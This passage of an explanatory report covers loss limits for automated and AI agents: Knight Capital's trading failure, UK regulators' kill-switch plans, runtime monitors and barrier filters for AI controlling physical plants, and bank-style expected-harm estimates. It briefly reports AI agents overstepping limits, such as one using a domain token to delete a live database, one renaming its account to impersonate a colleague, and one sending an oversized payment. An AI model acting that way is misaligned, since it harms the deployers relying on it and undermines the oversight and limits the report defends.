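In the United States, exchanges normally halt all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and they can pause trading in a single share for five minutes after a sharp move in its price. Knight's purchases and sales roughly balanced, so they may have had little effect on an index, but they had a much larger effect on single shares. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A pause in one share would still have left Knight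 free to trade the rest, and a pause comes only after the price has moved and other investors have traded at a distorted price.

A firm-level kill switch stops a whole system at once, before anyone has found the cause. Knight had an automatic version for some strategies in one of its trading groups, which stopped trading if profits or losses passed a limit. SMARS had nothing similar. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally among the lessons for other brokers. Such a switch would not have disposed of the shares Knight already held, so the savings would have depended on how soon it triggered.

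Knight's compliance reviews missed all this because staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. They concluded that Knight met the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was much larger and had already left Knight short of the capital that brokers must hold.

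Most of the controls in the table would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer. A gift has no price for a collar to check, and it does not pass through an exchange that could halt trading. The transfer was also over before anyone could have reached a kill switch. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped it, whether the cause was the restart or the decimal point, as long as the wallet, not the agent, enforced the limit. The wallet would also have to calculate the amount itself. If it relied on the agent's arithmetic, the same misplaced decimal point could make a transfer of $441,000 look like one of $441.

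The limit would still have allowed 441 transfers of $1,000, so the wallet would also have needed a daily cap on the total. According to Chloe, some developers are trying designs that let an agent make small payments alone but require a second person's signature or a delay for larger ones. These designs restore some of the time to reconsider that a blockchain removes.

### Kill switches and expectations for agents in the UK

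British authorities spent much of 2026 considering how far existing controls would work for AI agents. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had told Reuters that the main new risk was "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). She said the FCA would apply its existing rules, which hold senior managers responsible and require firms to put customers' interests first.

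The Bank of England sounded less sure by the following June. In the speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential change of approach after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

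Breeden also suggested a possible market-wide kill switch or circuit breaker, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This was still a subject for research. The Bank was running experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd. In one of these experiments, Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

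A market-wide switch would be most useful if agents at many firms reacted alike and amplified a fall in prices. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned of such amplification in November. A market-wide switch would be a poor defence against an error at one firm, like Knight's. It would stop every firm, probably after most of the damage was done, when a limit inside the firm at fault could have acted within a second or so. Each firm would therefore still need its own switch alongside a market-wide one.

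In its November assessment, the committee found that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. This approach is sensible, but it depends on firms measuring that authority correctly.

The FCA has focused on individual agents and the firms that deal with them. In October it announced plans for a framework that would cover an agent's identity, the authority a customer has delegated to it, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

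Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's main worry is agents that do more than give information and start moving money, arranging loans or making investments at speed and scale. A technology company whose agent does these things may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it does not think of itself as a financial firm. Regulated firms remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others. These firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

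Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents. According to Albu, a bank needs a way to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. A bank that knew an agent's payment limits could refuse any payment above them. Because the bank would enforce this cap outside the model, it would hold even if the agent had lost track of its balance.

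Customers also have a say in those limits. The FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Approving each payment would probably have caught Lobstar Wilde's extra digits, if the person had read the amount. Preset limits are more convenient, but how well they protect the customer depends on how well they are chosen, and the coverage of the expectations mentions no standard amount. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA followed up on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice, and again said that agents need clear limits.

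It is less clear who pays when a limit fails. In June, Breeden listed liability for mistaken transactions among the open questions, and the Financial Policy Committee still regarded liability and compensation as unresolved in November. For now, a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong person may not know whether the bank or the agent's maker will refund it, or whether anyone will.

Few UK financial firms have gone this far yet. In October the Bank and the FCA published their latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the full set of questions about agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) gives the results for this group:

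| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any deployed agent | 80% |
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with little human involvement in real time | 2% |
| Trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the next year | At most 9% for any of these |

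In a group of this size, 2% is about two firms and 9% about nine. The regulators say the results describe only the firms that took part. Each firm also counts equally, whether it is a small broker or a large bank, so the percentages do not show how much money the agents can reach. Still, the results are consistent with Breeden's remark that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

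The survey's scale measures how independently an agent acts, not how much it could lose. SMARS used no AI and only followed predefined rules, so it would have ranked near the bottom of such a scale, yet it lost $460 million because nothing limited its total exposure. The 46% of firms whose agents act within predefined rules may therefore have more at stake than the label suggests, depending on whether those rules cap the amount at risk and whether the agent can get around them. Only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

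## AI that controls physical infrastructure

Aircraft, power grids and chemical plants have limits set by physics as well as limits chosen by people, and an AI system controlling this equipment could exceed a physical limit with a single wrong setting. Engineers usually guard against this by putting a simpler protective system between the controller and the equipment.

### How physical margins run out

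A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots often approach a runway at about 1.3 times the speed at which the aircraft would stall in level flight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at that speed the wing could produce about 1.7 times the lift it needs in level flight. But a banked aircraft needs extra lift to hold its height, and at a bank of about 54 degrees it needs all the lift the wing can produce. A controller that banked this steeply on approach would use up the whole margin without changing the speed.

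On a power grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Operators keep reserve capacity for this, typically enough to replace the largest single source. If the frequency falls too far, automatic relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. A reserve of 1,000 megawatts covers the loss of one 1,000-megawatt station but only half the loss of two. The reserve also has to start supplying power before the frequency falls low enough to trigger the relays.

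A chemical reactor can start to heat uncontrollably well below the temperature that would damage the vessel. Many reactions release heat faster as they get hotter, and a rise of 10°C can roughly double the rate. The cooling system removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Above a certain temperature, even full cooling cannot keep up, and the reactor keeps getting hotter.

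Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish between states that are allowed and states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it will. If *v* is the car's speed, *d* its distance from the wall and *a* the strongest braking it can manage, it is safe only while

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

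A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 14 metres from half that speed. The useful margin is the distance left to the limit, divided by the distance the system will travel before a correction can stop it. Once this ratio drops below one, nobody can prevent the accident, even if every instrument still shows a permitted value.

### AI that advises and AI that sends commands

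An AI system that only advises an operator cannot use up such a margin unless the operator follows bad advice. One that sends commands can do so directly. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes examples of AI use at each level of a plant:

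| Level | Examples of AI use | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers for pumps, valves and machines | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state | Sometimes the controller itself |
| Supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment faults | An operator, after an alert |
| Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations | Operators and maintenance staff |
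| Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data | Mostly office and security staff |

On this evidence, AI mostly advises, and language models are typically used on the business side, often with data exported from the plant. But the examples include potential uses as well as established ones, and they give no count of sites. CISA reports that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, such as models that predict a grid's frequency, and expects future devices to use it to modify control. Because an operator may acquire an AI controller through a routine equipment upgrade, CISA wants contracts to disclose AI features and let the operator turn them off.

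Some AI systems already send commands to physical equipment. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, after two years of only making recommendations. A local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators. Direct control by learned models is more familiar in vehicles and drones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these machines increasingly include foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

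CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For AI that only advises, CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system standing access to that network. This prevents a wrong maintenance forecast from moving a valve directly, but a person who trusts the forecast might still move it.

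No direct successor to this guidance seems to have appeared, but two related documents came out in 2026. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that the US standards institute NIST would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control. Their examples of systems that operators may use include autonomous robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers". In May, several of the agencies behind the earlier guidance published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents in ordinary IT systems. It recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it opens by observing that they increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. If that observation is right, some organizations already use agents for riskier work than the document recommends.

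No major accident at a power grid, waterworks or industrial plant appears to have been publicly attributed to an AI controller, although a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The lack of such accidents at these facilities is only mildly reassuring, since few AI systems seem to have controlled them and nobody publishes how many hours those systems have run. The case for protective systems is based mainly on experience with human pilots and conventional software.

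### A complex controller with a simple backup

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor saw the danger from another aircraft and called three times over the radio for a recovery, but had no way to move the controls. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's commands while it operates and overriding the unsafe ones.

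The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, predicts whether the system is about to leave the set of states from which it can recover. If so, a switch hands control to a backup controller, which engineers have also verified. In the F-16 the complex controller was a person, but it could also be a neural network. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design as a way to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update controllers while the systems ran.

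This approach is attractive for AI because the proof of safety does not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after each update. A company could therefore replace its AI model every month and keep the same monitor. The limit is enforced outside the model, like a wallet's cap on large transfers. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and the backup doesn't make a bad controller useful.

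A monitor can be too cautious as well as too lax. Its designers have to estimate the region from which the backup can recover, and if the estimate is too conservative, the backup takes over when there is no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) stresses that conservative estimates reduce the design's practical value. The paper's method fits the estimate to the current situation, and the experiments include a physical platform under a machine-learning controller trained by imitation.

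The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system treated needless interventions as a safety problem. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a psychological study of the system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find the right moment to intervene, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A plant manager who loses production whenever an AI controller's monitor raises a false alarm has the same reason to disable the monitor.

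Zheng and colleagues recommend a stricter arrangement for foundation models, in which the models would help interpret sensor data and propose plans but would not directly control the machine. A Simplex layer would supervise any learned controller that did control it. They also want a component that cannot reliably identify what it has detected to report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess as fact. This matters because a simple monitor cannot easily check whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, though it can check a water level against a number.

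### The control-barrier condition

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function instead allows a system to approach its limit, but more and more slowly. Engineers choose a safety function *h*, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The condition has two parts:

*h* ≥ 0

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

In words, the safety function must stay at or above zero, and its rate of change must stay at or above minus a constant, *α*, times its current value. Far from the limit, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If *h* always falls as fast as the condition allows, its value after time *t* is

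*h*(*t*) = *h*(0)*e*<sup>−*αt*</sup>

which approaches zero but never reaches it.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem from the 1940s that restricts the rate of change only at the boundary of the safe region. The modern condition applies throughout the region, which lets software use it as a filter. At each moment, the filter replaces the controller's command *u*<sub>AI</sub> with the nearest command *u* that satisfies the condition, which is the one that minimizes (*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>)². A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged.

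The function *h* must be chosen carefully. For the car approaching a wall, *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² is a better choice than the distance *d*, because it reaches zero at the last moment when full braking still works, whereas *d* can be positive when the car is already going too fast to stop.

### A tank with an imperfect gauge and a slow pump

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows at 5 metres. At full speed the pump raises the level by 20 centimetres a minute when no water is leaving. The filter assumes this worst case. If *L* is the level in metres, then *h* = 5 − *L*, and *h* falls exactly as fast as the water rises. With *α* set at 0.2 per minute, the barrier condition becomes

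rate of rise ≤ 0.2 × (5 − *L*) metres per minute

Up to 4 metres, the filter permits at least 20 centimetres a minute, so it never changes the AI system's orders. At 4.5 metres it permits 10 centimetres a minute, so if the AI system orders full speed, the filter sends an order for half speed instead.

Now suppose the gauge can be wrong by 10 centimetres and the pump takes two minutes to respond to a command. If the gauge reads low, the filter will let the true level creep past 5 metres, and the tank will overflow. The delay is more serious. After an order to stop, the pump may run at full speed for two more minutes and add 40 centimetres. To allow for both, the filter has to add half a metre to every reading:

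*h* = 5 − (reading + 0.1 + 0.4) = 4.5 − reading

| Gauge reading | Fastest permitted rise, perfect equipment | Fastest permitted rise, with gauge error and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 20 cm/min (full speed) | 20 cm/min (full speed) |
| 4.0 m | 20 cm/min (full speed) | 10 cm/min |
| 4.5 m | 10 cm/min | 0 |
| 4.8 m | 4 cm/min | 0 |

A Simplex switch for the same tank could run the pump at full speed until the gauge read 4.5 metres, then stop it. In the worst case, the true level would then be 4.6 metres and would peak at exactly 5 metres. The ratio of room left to room needed would be one, which leaves no margin, so a careful engineer would stop the pump earlier. The switch wastes less time than the filter, but Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out equipment.

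Allowing for 40 centimetres is often too cautious, because the pump may have been running slowly. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) instead uses the commands already sent to predict the state of the system when a new command will take effect. If the pump has run at quarter speed for the past two minutes, the level will rise by only 10 centimetres before a new command takes effect. But longer delays usually make these predictions less accurate, so some of the allowance has to stay.

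A filter cannot recall a command that has already been sent, so *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explicitly assumes that the earlier commands were safe. If someone switches on the filter when the tank is at 4.8 metres and the pump has been at full speed for two minutes, the water will rise to 5.2 metres whatever the filter does.

### Where the protection fails

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the plant. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), for instance, the monitor uses a nominal model to predict the future state and switches to the backup if the prediction is unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees become invalid if the real system deviates significantly from its model.

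Suppose sediment has narrowed the tank, so the pump raises the level by 25 centimetres a minute instead of 20. The water now rises 50 centimetres during the delay, and the switch that was just adequate lets it reach 5.1 metres, even though the monitor has worked as designed. CISA lists this kind of drift in process models among the risks of bringing AI into a plant. Designers can allow for a range of possible plants, but this requires a larger margin and leaves less usable tank. Ames and colleagues add that a control-barrier filter tends to bring a system back if noise or modelling errors push it over the limit. This helps when a robot strays out of its lane, but it can't undo permanent damage such as a burst vessel.

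A faulty sensor can lead an AI system to act unsafely even when its model is correct. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows how to convert a known bound on measurement error into extra margin, and warns that an excessive correction makes the controller overreact to tiny changes. But if the tank's gauge sticks at 3 metres, its error has no bound. The AI system keeps filling the tank and the monitor doesn't intervene, because both rely on the same reading. A second, independent gauge would catch this. A plausibility check might too, since a pump that has run at full speed for five minutes with the outlet closed should have raised the level by a metre.

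Bad data can also make a protective system cause an accident. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after conventional automatic software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In each case, the software was acting on false readings from a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the air. The F-16 system avoids this danger because it does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is reasonable when a competent pilot is flying, but if an AI model is in control, switching off the monitor leaves the model unsupervised. A plant would then need to hand control to something else.

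The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop and an aeroplane can circle. Stopping the pump is safe if overflow is the only danger, but if the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, the reactor would overheat once the tank ran dry. A monitor that checks only for overflow would allow that. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether the popular idea of guardrails is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. For the tank, these would be a lower limit as well as an upper one, and a second source of water in case the pump fails.

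A national grid can't be stopped safely the way a car can be parked, because a shutdown is the accident its operators want to avoid. CISA recommends that operators be able to return any process using AI to traditional automation or manual operation, and that they decide in advance how poor the AI system's output must be to trigger the change. Conventional automation is probably the better fallback if it still works, since it can take over without warning and has a long record. It may have to meet a safety integrity level, an industrial rating that limits how often a protective function may fail.

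Manual operation is a limited fallback when AI fails. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The industry coalition that cited this figure was arguing for better protection against attacks, but a plant would need the same staff and skills after an ordinary AI failure. Borrowing skilled staff from other sites would be difficult if many sites lost the same software at once, as happened in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. If a plant can run manually for two days but its controller takes a week to repair, manual operation covers less than a third of the outage.

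## Measuring how much one error can cost

The margin of safety depends on the largest loss that one error could cause. A deployer who wants to compare two agents, or decide whether an agent is worth running, also needs to know how much its errors will cost on average. Banks have made such estimates about their loans for decades. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, adapt the banks' method to AI agents.

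### From bad loans to bad actions

Suppose a bank has lent a company $100,000. It puts the chance of default within a year at 2% and expects to lose 40% of the money if the company defaults. The expected loss is 2% of 40% of $100,000, or $800. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, multiply the same three factors, which bankers call the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure at default. Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge and the money they set aside. They hold capital against losses far above the average, up to a level that losses should exceed only once in a thousand years under the Basel formula.

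Nagaraj and Lee replace each factor with a counterpart for agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity after recovery × blast radius

An agent that tidies a customer database might have a 5% chance of making a wrong deletion in one session. Each record permanently lost costs the company $20, but the company can usually restore 85% of what the agent deletes, so the average loss is $3 per deleted record. If a wrong deletion typically affects 5,000 records, the expected harm is 0.05 × $3 × 5,000, or $750 a session.

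Halving any of the three factors would halve this figure, so the company can look for the cheapest one to reduce. However, halving the error rate would not change the margin of safety.

Nagaraj and Lee say that the multiplication is exact only if harm grows in proportion to the size of the loss. The 5,000th lost record would then have to do as much harm as the first, which is doubtful for a company whose customers might all leave after a large enough loss. Harms without a common unit, such as lost money and leaked records, also need separate calculations.

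### How the error rate adds up over many steps

The first factor depends on how many chances the agent has to go wrong. If one step is harmful with probability *h*, it is harmless with probability 1 − *h*. When every step carries the same risk and the errors are independent, all *T* steps are harmless with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

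1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

In a session of 12 steps, this comes to about 4.7% if *h* is 0.004 and 91% if *h* is 0.18.

This probability grows almost in proportion to the number of steps at first and then levels off, since it can't exceed 100%. Going from 12 steps to 24 raises the 4.7% to 9.2%, slightly less than double, and the 91% to 99%. Nagaraj and Lee wrongly say that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" (more than doubles it) when *h* is small. Their practical point still holds, because an agent that runs longer between human reviews is more likely to do harm.

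The formula counts a session with five harmful actions the same as a session with one. At an *h* of 0.18, a 12-step session contains an average of 2.16 harmful actions. If each does separate damage, the deployer should multiply the damage from one action by 2.16 instead of 0.91. This average, *h* × *T*, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Only steps that could do harm belong in *T*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

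It is harder to establish whether *h* stays constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time might explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks. At a constant rate, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord had concluded by 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

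Zhao shows that we cannot settle this with the usual data, because each task has only one length and some tasks are harder than others. If agents fail at a rate of 10% a minute on hard tasks and 1% a minute on easy ones, then after half an hour most of the runs still going will be on easy tasks. The average failure rate will have dropped, even though the rate within each task never changed.

Zhao therefore compared the same steps in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of sums in which each result fed into the next, so a program could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. A second model did even worse on the longer version. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain more of the drop than anything else. Far fewer runs got all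 48 steps right than a constant error rate would produce.

A wrong sum is not a harmful action, and both models are much weaker than the best ones now available. But the result is a good reason to measure *h* in sessions as long as the real ones, because a rate from short tests may be too low.

### How much recovery can undo, and how far an action reaches

Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If staff notice 90% of wrong deletions in time and can repair 80% of those, they recover 72%, and 28% of the harm remains.

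Agents seem poor at noticing their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

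The study left out successful runs, including any in which the agents caught and fixed an error, so these figures don't estimate how recoverable errors are. The classifications also come from a single reading of each run by Anthropic's model Claude. The findings still suggest that a deployer should count only on recovery that someone other than the agent has tested.

An average recovery rate can also mislead, since some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging each action the loss that would remain after recovery in an unusually bad case, typically the 95th percentile. In a simulation of purchasing agents, the firm recovers 75% of a mistaken purchase on average. A $100,000 mistake therefore costs $25,000 on average, but one in twenty costs $52,000 or more, so the charge is $52,000. Where money is the wrong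 unit, the charge becomes a list of separate amounts for data, availability and so on. The paper calls setting these charges the main unsolved problem.

Blast radius is difficult to estimate because it includes permissions that haven't been used. Banks have the same problem with credit lines. A customer who owes $2,000 on a $10,000 line may well draw more before defaulting, so the bank adds part of the unused $8,000 to its exposure. If it adds half, the exposure is $6,000.

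Nagaraj and Lee argue that an agent's dormant permissions need similar treatment, though they offer no figures for how much to add. The token at PocketOS, for example, was meant for managing web domains, and its exposure would have looked like a few domain settings until the agent used it to delete a database. A deployer estimating the average loss might reasonably count only a fraction of such permissions, but an estimate of the largest credible loss should include them all, because the agent could use any of them in a single mistaken command.

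*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates blast radius from things a deployer can look up, such as the number of files involved, whether a command covers everything that matches a pattern, and whether it reaches live systems. It checks its loss estimates against 31 public events, including Equifax's $575 million settlement over a 2017 data breach. These events help show how large a loss could be, but not how often AI agents cause one, because they are not claims for damage by agents.

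### Why the factors worsen together

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently, and often they don't. Suppose a company spends one day in ten moving its databases to new servers. On those days its agent meets unfamiliar settings and makes more mistakes, the backups are paused, and the agent holds a temporary administrator's token.

| | Ordinary day | Moving day | Average over all days |
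|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Share of the harm that remains after recovery | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Value within reach | $100,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 | $39,600 | $4,050 |

Multiplying the three averages gives $450. The true average is $4,050, nine times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the moving days. Calculating the expected harm under each condition before averaging avoids this mistake.

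Banks call this pattern wrong-way risk. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate it by simulating 500,000 sessions of an agent that handles customer requests. In 3% of the sessions, the per-step rate of financially harmful actions rises from 0.004 to 0.18, recoverability falls from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Treating the factors as independent gives an expected loss of $838 a session, but the simulated average is $1,775. One session in a thousand loses at least $373,084 (the 99.9% quantile). Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% are among the 3% in which all three factors worsen.

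Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters to illustrate the pattern and did not estimate them from real agents, so the dollar figures are not forecasts. Also, an attacker causes the bad sessions in their model, and would deliberately hide the damage and seek wider access. Ordinary errors involve no such intent, so their factors probably move together less often. But those factors can still share a cause, as on the moving days. At PocketOS, the backups were in the same volume as the data, so a single command increased the damage and removed the quickest means of repair.

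### A refund agent with a budget of $100 a day

The same arithmetic can run in the other direction, from a tolerable loss to a tolerable error rate. Say an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, and nothing stops it from sending $100,000 in any one of them. The firm cannot get the money back, and it is willing to lose $100 a day on average. If every error sends the full amount, the tolerable error rate *p* satisfies

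*p* × 1,000 × $100,000 = $100

so *p* is one in a million. Even demonstrating such a rate would take about three million test refunds without an error. If the most the agent could send were $1,000, one error in 10,000 would be tolerable.

An agent that meets the one-in-a-million target loses an average of $100 a day, which is within the firm's budget. But it loses nothing for about 1,000 days, on average, and then loses $100,000 at once. If the firm can survive a loss of only $20,000, its margin of safety is 0.2, and the first such error will ruin it. The chance of at least one error is about 31% in the first year and 84% within five years.

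Quite different risks can share the same average. In each row of this table, the firm loses an average of $100 a day:

| Pattern of errors | How often | Loss each time | 99th percentile of daily losses | Average loss on the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of up to $1,000, one error in 10,000 | Every 10 days | $1,000 | $1,000 | About $1,500 |
| Refunds of up to $100,000, one error in a million | Every 1,000 days | $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
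| A faulty update misdirects a whole day's refunds of $100,000 each | Once in a million days | $100 million | $0 | $10,000 |

The 99th percentile, a popular measure of risk in banks, makes the two ruinous patterns look safer than the harmless one, because the ruinous losses fall on fewer than 1% of days. The last column, which bankers call expected shortfall, averages the losses beyond that percentile, so it still counts a rare disaster.

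Nagaraj and Lee prefer expected shortfall for this reason. In their simulation, the 99th percentile loss is $16,764 a session, but the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 1%, is about $166,000. With enough review and better recovery, the percentile falls below their $2,500 limit, but the expected shortfall never does, because a few large transfers still get through and nobody can reverse them.

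Even expected shortfall gives the same $10,000 for a loss of $100,000 and a loss of $100 million, so a firm has to look at the size of the loss itself to know whether it would survive. The third pattern also shows that "one error" can mean one bad update repeated a thousand times, much as one missed server at Knight Capital produced millions of orders.

### Starting from ruin and working backwards

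In an ordinary stress test, a bank takes a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether it would survive. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee consider this the better method when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they expect to be normal with agents.

For PocketOS, failure would have meant losing customers' bookings with no way to restore them. The live database and every backup the company could reach were in one volume, so deleting that volume would be enough to cause this. The next step would be to find every credential that allowed the deletion. Someone doing this search could have found the token without having to imagine how an agent would come to use it.

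The refund firm could do the same with its $20,000. One refund above that amount would ruin it, and so would 21 refunds of $1,000 if they went out before anyone noticed. As with Lobstar Wilde's wallet, a limit on each payment would prevent only the single large refund.

Working backwards is also a good way to test limits that a firm has already set. At a million sessions a year, a rule that allows at most one irreversible catastrophe in 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review alone reduces the rate to about 0.66 in 1,000, which complies with the rule but would still mean about 660 catastrophes a year. This is part of their case for preventing irreversible actions outright.

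A reverse stress test does not produce a probability, and it can miss a route that nobody on the staff knows about. But it needs much less data than the expected-harm formula. In an afternoon, a company can list what its tokens permit, whereas estimating an error rate of one in a million may take years.

### Scoring trust against risk

Some researchers don't measure risk in money. Shi and colleagues, for example, use a safety margin ratio, which divides trust by risk. Trust is the product of several scores between 0 and 1 for factors such as where the agent's information came from, how certain the model is, and how reliable the tool is. Risk is the highest of three scores, which cover how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how many systems it could affect.

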